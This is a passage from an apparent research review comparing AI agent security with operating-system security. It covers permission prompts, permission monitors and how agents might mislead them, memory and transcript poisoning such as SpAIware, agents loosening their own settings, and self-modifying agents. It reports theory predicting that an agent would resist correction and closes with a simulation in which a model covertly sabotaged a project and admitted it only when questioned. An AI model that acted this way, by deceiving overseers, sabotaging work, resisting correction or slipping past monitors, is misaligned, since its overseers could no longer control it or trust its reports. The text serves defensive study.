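However, the size of the effect does not transfer to permission prompts, where it could be larger or smaller than nine points. Participants in the political experiments formed an opinion over several minutes of conversation, and it had no consequences for them. Someone at a permission prompt usually decides in seconds, and approving can delete files. Users also want the task finished, which gives them a reason to agree that the participants didn't have. The experiments also don't show that agents would try to persuade users without being told to. Yan's and Anthropic's studies of permission prompts did not test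 persuasion, since Yan deliberately used neutral wording and Anthropic changed only the command.

An agent's ability to argue hardly matters for many users, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command without hearing any argument for it. It matters more for people who read the prompts, and the prompts are useful because these people read them.

Even these people could approve a harmful request if the agent keeps repeating it. If a user refuses the request 90% of the time, and the agent asks five times in different words, the chance of at least one approval is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. This assumes that the answers are independent, but someone who understood the request the first time would probably refuse it again unless the new wording hid that it was the same request. In the off-switch game, the robot had to accept whatever errors the human made, but an agent that writes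 its own requests can make such errors more likely.

### The user as part of the trusted computing base

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in an agent's trusted computing base. It does not include the user, but under a separate principle, "Human Weak Link", it warns that people may approve prompts they do not understand, write policies that allow too much or introduce bugs into the monitor.

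If the policy allows whatever the user approves, though, the guarantee depends on the user's answers as much as on the monitor's code. The user is then, by definition, part of the trusted computing base, but fits Anderson's requirements poorly. Users write broad rules that settle many requests without asking them. The agent can tamper with the check by influencing users through the text of its requests. And nobody can verify in advance how users will answer.

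Designers still have good reasons to ask for the user's approval. Approval can authorise an action as well as provide evidence that it is safe. For example, only the user can decide whether to spend their money on a particular flight. The user is also not the usual point of failure in known attacks, since only two of the paper's eleven cases involve a human mistake of this kind.

Designers can reduce how much depends on a user's quick approval. A sandbox limit that no prompt can lift holds whatever the user clicks. Claude Code has a softer version, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". When automated approval is on, certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, are always supposed to be blocked. A user who wants to allow one of these actions has to leave that mode or run the command personally. An agent can still try to persuade the user to do either, but both take more than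 clicking a button.

### Models that grant permission

Claude Code and Codex CLI can now send permission requests to a second model, called a permission monitor, instead of the user. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code's monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) and did no worse later in a session. The testers blocked only six of the dangerous commands that the monitor allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, so reviewers as inattentive as these would add almost nothing as a second check.

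A monitor could still break down or be misled. Li and colleagues tested what happens when it breaks down. They gave the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI five kinds of failed reply: a malformed one, an empty one, a server error, a dropped connection and no answer for 100 seconds. In all ten combinations, the harness blocked the action, though only after one to three minutes of retries. Engineers call this failing closed. It is the right behaviour for a security check, because attackers would have a reason to crash a monitor if its failure let actions through.

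The ten actions were blocked when the monitor gave no usable answer, so they don't show how well it recognises danger. When the monitors worked normally, Codex CLI's approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. The one refusal involved a harmless test file, and the accompanying message told the agent it could try another tool.

Li and colleagues examined what each monitor receives but did not try to mislead either one. Although the monitors are separate from the agent, both receive the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote. Codex CLI's monitor also receives the agent's justification and tool output, which may come from strangers. Its verdict goes into a file that the agent can write to.

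Anthropic says it designed Claude Code's monitor to reduce this problem. The harness removes the agent's prose and all tool output, and passes on only the user's messages and the tool calls. The agent therefore cannot tell the monitor that the user already approved something or that a file belongs to it. When the engineers included the removed text, the monitor did worse on a set of actions in which agents had overstepped. Removing this text is one of the clearest ways to protect a reviewer from persuasion, and it is easier to do for a model than for a person who is already reading the agent's messages. The protection is incomplete because the agent still writes the commands, including any file names and scripts in them.

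The monitor also makes ordinary mistakes. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite a project's history. Outside testers have found attacks that get past this monitor, and some still worked after Anthropic strengthened it.

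After the monitor refuses three requests in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops relying on it and asks the user. This makes sense when the monitor is too strict, but it also means that an agent which keeps proposing bad actions eventually reaches someone who approves 97% of prompts. The user may pay more attention to a rare prompt than to the fiftieth of the day, and it could help if the prompt stated how many requests the monitor has just refused. When nobody is there to answer, Claude Code ends the process.

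### Better questions

One remedy is to have the harness, rather than the agent, describe the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note get the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a prompt that describes only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

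Eighty volunteers reviewed such requests, 20 using each of four designs. Half of the 960 decisions concerned requests that violated the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer received | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
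| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last design, the prompt quotes the user's original instruction and states what the action would do, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. These facts come from software that records the agent's actions, not from the agent. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information added about eight points after adjustment, but the interval ran from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening, so the extra gain could be due to chance. The experiment supports showing people recorded facts, but it had no version in which the agent wrote a persuasive explanation, so it does not measure how much protection those facts give against a misleading agent.

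Showing the exact command is often not enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in that script. If the agent wrote the script, it also wrote the part of the request that the prompt doesn't show.

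Good prompts take time to read. Answering 50 of them at 33 seconds each takes almost half an hour, about twice as long as answering 50 prompts with short descriptions, so they are practical only if users see fewer of them.

### Fewer decisions, or larger ones

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tired reviewer about everything can be less safe than asking rarely. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of when this would be true. A tester caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 prompts. If a filter passed on so few requests that the reviewer stayed fresh, it would need to pass on only about 30% of the dangerous commands for the reviewer to catch as many as a tired reviewer who sees everything, because $0.3 \times 17\% \approx 5\%$. Both catch rates are very low, but a better filter would raise the second one considerably.

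Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts do not automatically lead to more careful answers. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first set a general rule, not tied to any particular task, of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the participants who set them also blocked a smaller share of the overreaching actions, by about 20 percentage points.

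Participants mostly used the rules to put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Some of the group with rules joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

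Asking users about larger decisions looks more promising than asking them about general rules. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates do not measure the same thing, because people often reject a plan when they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people will engage with questions about things they care about and understand. But a plan leaves out the exact commands, so something else has to check those.

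In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make permission decisions. They recommend letting users reject a whole approach, not just one action, which would help with repeated requests. A user could then rule out deleting files to solve the problem, instead of refusing one deletion command after another. The harness would still have to recognise when a new command belongs to the rejected approach, which takes judgement. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

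### Actions that users can undo

A careless approval does less damage if the user can reverse it. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These answers are evidence of demand, but they don't measure how much harm reversibility prevents. Current products also let users undo less than they might assume.

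Claude Code saves checkpoints that can restore earlier versions of the code and the conversation. Li and colleagues report that, according to its documentation, these checkpoints do not undo changes made through the shell and miss most edits by sub-agents. Agents also do much of their riskiest work through the shell. No checkpoint can retrieve an email or a payment once it is sent, although a harness could delay sending either for a few minutes.

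Permission prompts can take these differences into account. Claude Code's auto mode already lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without the monitor's approval, because developers can review and reverse those edits through version control. Users can then give more attention to payments, messages and deletions outside the folder, provided the prompt makes clear which actions they cannot undo.

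## Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some of the files an agent can edit are its own notes and settings. The agent reloads them at the start of later sessions, so a single edit can change its behaviour long after the user has forgotten approving it. People who design controls for agents also tend to assume that an agent hasn't changed since its owner set it up. Operating systems have several ways to ensure this for ordinary programs, and some of them work for agents too.

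### How an operating system keeps a program the same

The NX (no-execute) bit stops a processor from running data as code, but an attacker could also try to overwrite a program's existing code in memory. Most modern systems therefore follow a rule called "write xor execute", under which a page of memory may be writable or executable but not both at once. A program that generates code as it runs, such as a web browser, typically writes the code to a page and then has the kernel make that page executable.

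This protects a program only while it is running. The publisher can protect the file on disk by adding a digital signature, a number computed from the file with a secret key. If anyone alters the file, the signature no longer matches, and the operating system can refuse to run the file. Verified boot applies the same check to the operating system itself. Code built into the hardware checks the program that starts the kernel, and that program checks the kernel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites such hardware checks as a way to protect a trusted computing base from tampering.

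Logs need protection too, because an altered program could otherwise erase the evidence. Pirch and colleagues mention that Linux can mark a log file as append-only, which lets a process add entries but not change old ones.

Signatures and verified boot compare a program with an approved version. This can show that the program hasn't changed, but not that it was safe to begin with.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that reading the source code doesn't settle that question either. A compiler turns the source code that people write into the machine code that a processor runs. Thompson described a compiler with two secret additions. The first inserts a back door that accepts the attacker's password when the compiler compiles the login program. The second inserts both additions into a new version of the compiler when the old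 one compiles it.

The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one still contains the trick. A signature wouldn't reveal it, because the publisher would have built and signed the program in good faith.

### What counts as an agent's code

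An agent's program, in the ordinary sense, is its harness, which can be signed. But two copies of the same harness, running the same model, can behave very differently if they load different text. OpenClaw-style assistants keep their name and speaking style in text files, which they fill in after asking their owner questions.

| What the agent loads | Nearest equivalent on an ordinary computer | Who can change it besides the user |
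|---|---|---|
| Notes from earlier sessions | A program that starts at every login | The agent |
| Settings | System configuration | The agent, in some permission modes |
| Skills | Installed software | The skill's publisher |
| A saved session | A suspended process | The agent, in some products |
| The harness | The program itself | Its developer and, in OpenClaw, the agent |

Skills are the easiest of these to protect with existing methods. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people download from a marketplace. Li and colleagues found no code signing for skills and no requirement that skills declare their permissions. A publisher can replace a harmless skill with a malicious one after people have installed it, and anything the skill wrote into the agent's notes remains after they uninstall it. Li and colleagues recommend giving each skill a signature and a fixed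 version number, which the harness would check each time it loads the skill. This would prevent the substitution, as it does for ordinary software.

Reading a skill's text does not show what the skill will do. Pirch and colleagues note that a skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tool calls when it runs. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions with a different model, task or surrounding text. Like Thompson's compiler, the model stands between the text that people can inspect and the actions that follow. This matters even if nobody has planted anything in the model, because people can't yet predict the model's response from the text alone.

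### Settings, notes and saved sessions

Li and colleagues tested how easily agents can change the other files, using the three coding agents from their file and network experiments. In bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could all write to their own settings files. Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in the mode meant for file edits. Each test gave the same result in all five runs. Li and colleagues did not show that the products adopt the changes. If a product does adopt them, its agent could loosen its own restrictions for the next session.

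To test what happens to notes after they are written, the researchers had a scripted agent write text to a memory file. In all three products, the text reappeared in the model's input at the start of the next session. Notes in the user's general file loaded in every project, so a note written during one job could affect unrelated ones. Deleting the file didn't fully remove the note, because the session transcript still contained it.

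The feature is meant to load notes, so it is working as designed. The problem is that the products treat the text as instructions without checking where it came from.

Saved sessions turned out to be just as trusting. When a user resumes a session, the harness reads the old conversation back from a transcript file. Li and colleagues added a forged record to that file and resumed the session. All three products loaded the record as a message from the user, in 24 runs out of 24. They ignored records in the wrong format in 18 runs out of 18, which shows that they check a record's format but not its origin. (The researchers' first attempt used the wrong format, and all three products appeared to be safe.)

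A forged user message matters because developers train models to prioritize users' messages over tool output. Someone who can edit the transcript can make text appear to come from the user, so they don't need to persuade the model to obey a web page. The experiment used harmless text, though, and measured whether the products loaded it, not whether the model obeyed it.

Li and colleagues don't consider this an exploit, because it requires write access to the user's files. Agents often have that access. In bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because of a filter on a certain kind of shell command that wasn't meant to protect the transcript. An agent that obeyed a malicious web page in one session might therefore leave a fake user instruction in the transcript for the next session.

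None of the products restored the earlier permission mode when a session resumed, so a session that had run with its checks off did not automatically resume with them off. In Claude Code, a scheduled task survived the resume but did not run during the 200-second test.

The transcript is also the main record of what the agent did, so a forgery can mislead an investigator as well as the model. Li and colleagues want a separate, append-only log of every tool call, stored where the agent can't write to it. The harness could also sign each transcript record with a key that the agent's tools can't read, and check the signatures when the session resumes. This should work well for transcripts because only the harness needs to write them.

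### A memory that outsiders could write

SpAIware, a vulnerability in ChatGPT's macOS app, shows what can happen when untrusted text gets into an agent's notes. The app's Memories feature stores facts about the user for later conversations. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a malicious document or website could plant instructions there through prompt injection. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

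An ordinary prompt injection loses its effect when its text leaves the model's input, but this one came back with every conversation. The paper treats it mainly as a failure of tamper resistance, since a supposedly trusted store of the user's preferences accepted text from a third party. It was also a failure of information flow, because private conversations reached an outside server. The paper adds that the app violated least privilege, because it could contact arbitrary servers even when the user's request didn't require it.

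A direct remedy, borrowed from operating systems, is to prevent the agent from changing whatever defines it. NemoClaw does this for its configuration, which it stores in the container image, the fixed template from which the container starts, and which the agent cannot change. This is why the attacks on program files and configuration that worked against OpenClaw on its own failed against NemoClaw.

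Attacks on NemoClaw's memory and logs still succeeded. The weakness in the logs looks fixable, since Nanobot's logs withstood the same attack. Memory is harder to protect, because the attack on it worked against all three assistants on which the researchers could test it, and a container that made the memory read-only would also stop the assistant from remembering anything new.

### Why an agent's notes can't simply be locked

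People want an agent to remember that a project's tests take ten minutes, or that they prefer short answers. If the agent can't write such things down, it has to relearn them every session. Ordinary programs also save preferences, but a programmer decides in advance what each preference can affect. A word processor's list of custom spellings can't make it send an email. In an agent's notes, "the user likes short answers" and "the user wants invoices copied to this address" are both sentences, and what each one affects depends on how the model interprets it.

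Signing the notes wouldn't prevent an attack like SpAIware, because the agent writes the bad note itself and its signature would be valid. Signatures are useful on transcript records because they help detect records forged by someone other than the legitimate writer.

Recording where a note came from is more promising. The harness could label each note with the sources that were in the model's input when it was written, as FIDES does for data within a session. A note written after the agent had read a stranger's web page would then be untrusted. But loading that note would make the next session untrusted too, along with any notes written there. The harness could prevent some of this spread by loading only the notes relevant to a task, or by keeping simple facts in fixed fields that have no room for an instruction.

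Li and colleagues also recommend that someone review notes before they load, and cite existing work on versioned memory, which lets the owner restore an earlier state. Both would help, but a reviewer may still approve a harmful note that looks like a reasonable preference, and restoring an earlier version discards whatever the agent has learned since. Agents also shorten their memory when it gets too long, and Pirch and colleagues warn that injected text can survive this step. The text may be harder to recognise if the model has reworded it.

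### Which agents would change their own goals

So far the danger has come from outsiders and accidents, but an agent that understood it could rewrite itself might also have its own reasons to do so, or to refuse. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an ideal agent would rewrite itself.

Their agent has a utility function $u$, which scores how well things are going, and a policy $\pi$, which selects its actions. Each action can also replace the utility function or the policy for the next step. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which an agent might calculate the value $Q$ of an action:

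$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

$u_t$ is the agent's current utility function, and $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ are the utility function and policy it would have after the change. $V$ is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its current goal but assumes it will keep acting as it does now. The realistic agent also uses its current goal, but takes into account that a changed agent will act differently.

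In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest score. Suppose that it now wins half its games, for an average score of 0.5, and that after the change it would stop trying and win only 5%:

| Agent | Value per game if it leaves its goal alone | Value per game if it changes its goal | What it does |
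|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 0.05 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, the optimal choice is to switch to a utility function that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only new policies that serve its original goal equally well. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would keep its utility function, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement, an assumption Everitt and colleagues don't need.

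The realistic agent preserves its goal without any lock, as Omohundro had predicted intelligent systems would. This stability is useful if the goal is right, but it also protects mistakes. Everitt and colleagues expect an agent with the wrong goal to resist its designers' attempts to correct it, though they don't prove this, because their model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. If the designers meant the agent's goal to develop as it learned more, it would have an incentive to change itself so that it no longer learns in that way.

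By the same calculations, the ignorant agent has no reason to resist a correction, and the hedonistic agent would welcome any new goal that is easier to satisfy. None of the three agents accepts good changes while refusing bad ones. This is the problem of corrigibility again, and here the operating system's approach has an advantage. A signature stops both the program and attackers from changing the program's code, but the publisher can still issue a new version.

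The theory assumes that an agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. It also leaves open whether the realistic agent would tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, which would raise the agent's score without changing its goal. LLM agents don't calculate any of these values. They are probably closest to the ignorant type, because an agent can write a note to help finish today's task without working out how the note will affect next month's decisions.

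### Agents that edit their own code

Some researchers build agents to rewrite themselves. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this for most useful changes. For example, giving a coding agent another tool might help it or confuse it, depending on the model.

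*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests changes to an agent instead of requiring proof that they help. The system starts with one coding agent, whose only tools are a command line and a file editor. In each round, the system selects an agent from its archive. That agent examines its own results on a set of programming tasks, proposes an improvement and makes it in its own Python code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be selected, but weaker ones still can be, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

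After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had, for instance, given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

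Other systems can change more of themselves, or make changes while they are running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task, and Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine and patches its own running code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that decides what to improve is fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable in *Hyperagents*, so the agent can improve how it makes improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent can edit this step too.

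| System | What it may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | Any part of its code, given a proof | Nothing in principle |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and way of working | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the step that proposes improvements |
| Hyperagents | All of that, and the step that proposes improvements | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

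On the Polyglot programming benchmark, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The added freedom helped more outside programming. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, Hyperagents' best agents reached a median of 71% on new papers. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0% because its fixed step was written for programming. The starting agent also scored 0%, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand reached 59%, and the gap between 59% and 71% could be due to chance.

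Hyperagents also gave themselves persistent memory and a way to track their own performance. These improvements still helped when the researchers moved the agents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems. The memory is similar to the notes that make other agents hard to secure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

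The parts that stay fixed in these experiments are much like the ones an operating system would protect. The agents can rewrite nearly all of themselves, but not the tests used to evaluate them. Both teams ran their agents in sandboxes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records every change, so people can trace each version back to the first. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour. They suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it, which is close to a reference monitor.

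Such a part can protect only what it measures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent less safe with each generation while its score rises. The fixed part may also shrink. In preliminary experiments, Hyperagents could change how the system chooses parents, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its evaluation too. An agent with that ability would be in the same position as the chess player that found the bug.

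## Other comparisons, and whether a comparison changes what gets built

An engineer who thinks of a self-modifying agent as a process might decide differently about which parts of it stay fixed than one who thinks of it as a new employee. Both critics and defenders of operating system language tend to assume that comparisons influence design in this way. The assumption is plausible, but the best-known experiments on metaphor used paragraphs about crime, not software, and psychologists disagree about the results.

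### What an analogy carries over

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) describes which knowledge about a familiar thing people apply to an unfamiliar one. Someone told that the atom is like the solar system matches the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. They then discard attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), and try to keep relations, which connect objects (the planets revolve around the sun).

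They don't keep every relation. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner explains this with the *systematicity principle*, which is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction and orbit depend on one another, since the sun would revolve around a planet that outweighed it. Temperature has no role in that system. In symbols:

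$$
\begin{aligned}
A(b_i) &\not\to A(t_i)\\
R(b_i,b_j) &\to R(t_i,t_j)\\
R'\big(R_1(b_i,b_j),\,R_2(b_k,b_l)\big) &\to R'\big(R_1(t_i,t_j),\,R_2(t_k,t_l)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each $b$ is an object in the familiar domain, and each $t$ is its counterpart in the new one. $A$ is an attribute and $R$ is a relation. $R'$ connects two relations, such as when one causes the other. Relations connected this way are the most likely to transfer.

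Gentner's theory also fits "tool calls are system calls". In an operating system, the hardware blocks every other route to the disk, so a program has to ask the kernel, and a refusal by the kernel therefore keeps the file safe. A listener who transfers this whole causal chain will infer that a refusal by the harness keeps the file safe too. The theory covers which conclusions people draw, not whether they are true. In many agents the first link of the chain is missing because the shell offers another route to the file. David C objected to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection for a similar reason, which was that the comparison leads people to expect a fix that doesn't carry over.

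People also have to think of the right comparison. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, early research suggested that people often fail to recall relevant cases they know and tend to recall cases that look similar on the surface, though others later disputed these claims. If the early research is right, an agent with files and a shell will remind engineers of an operating system, and one that writes polite emails will remind them of a colleague, whether or not those comparisons are useful. A textbook checklist like the one Li and colleagues used helps because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

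### Beasts and viruses

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports an experiment in which 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city and said what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics in both versions. Among those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence, while most pointed to the statistics.

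Further experiments in the same paper tested when this happens. Changing a single word was enough (71% against 54%). Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a version without the metaphor had no effect, so thinking of the word did not by itself explain the result. When people could choose what to investigate, 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence.

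If engineers behave similarly, a comparison they learn before a system's details will influence them more than one they learn afterwards. The comparison might also affect which parts of the system they test.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They followed up *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 paper by the same pair in which people chose from a list of policies. Steen and colleagues added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem"), and in two of their four experiments they also asked people for their preferences before they read the text. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read, and the metaphor made no detectable difference. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect. The fourth had 1,026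 participants, and on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means a preference for enforcement, the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one policy on the list had changed its meaning. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to social reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. When neighbourhood watch is counted as reform, the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues shows a gap of about five percentage points in the predicted direction, and so does a new experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky. When it is counted as enforcement, the combined data show the opposite effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky justified the change with a separate survey, but the result isn't strong evidence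 because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment without the disputed policy. Of those who read about a beast, 61.0% preferred street patrols to education reform, against 53.4% of those who read about a virus. They report a statistically significant effect, but a direct comparison of two groups of that size gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 16 points for the difference. The effect is probably real but much smaller than the original 18 points. Political allegiance mattered much more in the same experiment, where 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols. An engineer's training and experience may likewise matter more than the choice of a word.

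### Engineers are a different audience

A short search found no experiment on whether a comparison changes how people design a secure system or an AI agent. The nearest studies each miss the question in some way:

- Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention earlier work in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they pictured flowing water or a teeming crowd. That is at least a technical subject, but nobody was building anything.
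- Mohapatra, Lydon-Staley and Bassett (2026), in *War in the Abstract*, tested war vocabulary in science writing on 801 people. It slightly lowered the credibility of what they read. The participants were lay readers.
- *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had language models rate cybersecurity strategies. When the researchers no longer asked for an evaluation of "risk reduction", ChatGPT gave one strategy a very high score, while the other models' ratings hardly changed. The judges here were models, and the researchers changed the criteria rather than a metaphor.
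- *What's in a Name?* (2020) examines how the US military came to treat the internet as a "domain" of conflict, like land or sea. A history of this kind can show that a term became entrenched in doctrine, but not what the military would have done with a different term.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether a comparison changes what engineers build. They could give two groups of engineers the same agent, describe it to one group as a process and to the other as a new employee, and compare the controls each group designs.

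Engineers clearly use analogies deliberately as a source of designs. MemGPT, for example, bases its memory management on that of operating systems. It is unproven whether a word also shifts engineers' decisions without their noticing. They may be less easily swayed than someone who reads one paragraph, because they work on a system for months and can test it. They may also choose the comparison after the design, because it describes what they have already built.

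### Borrowing too much or too little

The operating system comparison may have led designers to borrow too much, by trusting mechanisms that rely on conditions that don't hold for agents. Li and colleagues think designers borrowed too little. In their account, each protection in an operating system answered a specific threat. Rings and memory hardware stopped processes from interfering with one another, resource limits stopped one process from starving the rest, and signatures dealt with tampered software. Agents gained the corresponding functions one product feature at a time, while their makers treated the model as a cooperative component. The protections came late and "mostly as advice rather than enforcement".

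Several attacks on agents resemble familiar attacks on computers. Prompt injection resembles input that hijacks a program's control flow. Planting false notes in an agent's memory is like tampering with unprotected storage, and running up its token use is like exhausting the resources of a machine that doesn't limit their use.

This explanation fits the experiments on current products well, but it is less certain than the pattern they show. Makers who distrusted the model but released their products in a hurry would have left out the same protections. In 1972, Anderson's panel made nearly the same complaint about operating system designers, so the mistake is not unique to agents. And if Li and colleagues are right that agents were not designed as operating systems, it is hard to blame the metaphor for what their makers left out.

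The same paper also offers some support for the opposite diagnosis. It lists five problems for which no operating system defence transfers: the agent writes its own audit log, a resumed session accepts whatever it loads, no clock is trustworthy, tokens also cost money, and errors arrive as text. The list seems somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues recommend a standard remedy for the first problem, an append-only log outside the agent's reach. But the point about errors is good. A kernel reports a failure as a number from a fixed list, whereas an agent gets a sentence in the same input as its instructions. That sentence may contain another instruction, or just a tempting suggestion, like the message from Claude Code's permission monitor about trying another tool.

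One way to tell whether a problem comes from borrowing too little or too much from operating systems is to ask whether a faithful copy of the original mechanism would prevent it. A sandbox around the whole process would have closed the gap in Gemini CLI's file check, so that failure came from borrowing too little. Trusting an agent's notes because they are signed would be borrowing too much, because the agent can sign a bad note. The trained ranking of instructions can be both at once. It resembles a privilege ring but lacks the ring's mechanism, and anyone who takes the resemblance seriously may rely on it as if the mechanism were there.

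By this test, most of the failures that Li and colleagues and Pirch and colleagues demonstrated happened because the agent systems borrowed too little from operating systems. Copying operating systems faithfully would still leave the problems that come from an agent's goals and judgement, which other comparisons address more directly.

### The employee

A process has no motives of its own, uses the information its programmer gave it, and doesn't think about why the kernel refused a request. An employee has personal interests but usually shares many of the employer's aims, knows the organisation from the inside, and can understand a rule's purpose or look for a way round it. Employers therefore check references, extend trust gradually, require two people for sensitive steps, keep records and give staff a way to object.

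*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that shows what this comparison adds. An agent working as a researcher on a fictional AI project objected to an experiment, and the project lead then restricted its right to post in the team's discussion. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work while presenting it as legitimate. In eight more, it intervened without permission but told the team. Of the 11 other models, one acted covertly in one run, and the other ten never did in 200 runs. In the run the paper describes most fully, the agent admitted what it had done only after the project lead asked specific questions about whether the approved procedure had been followed.

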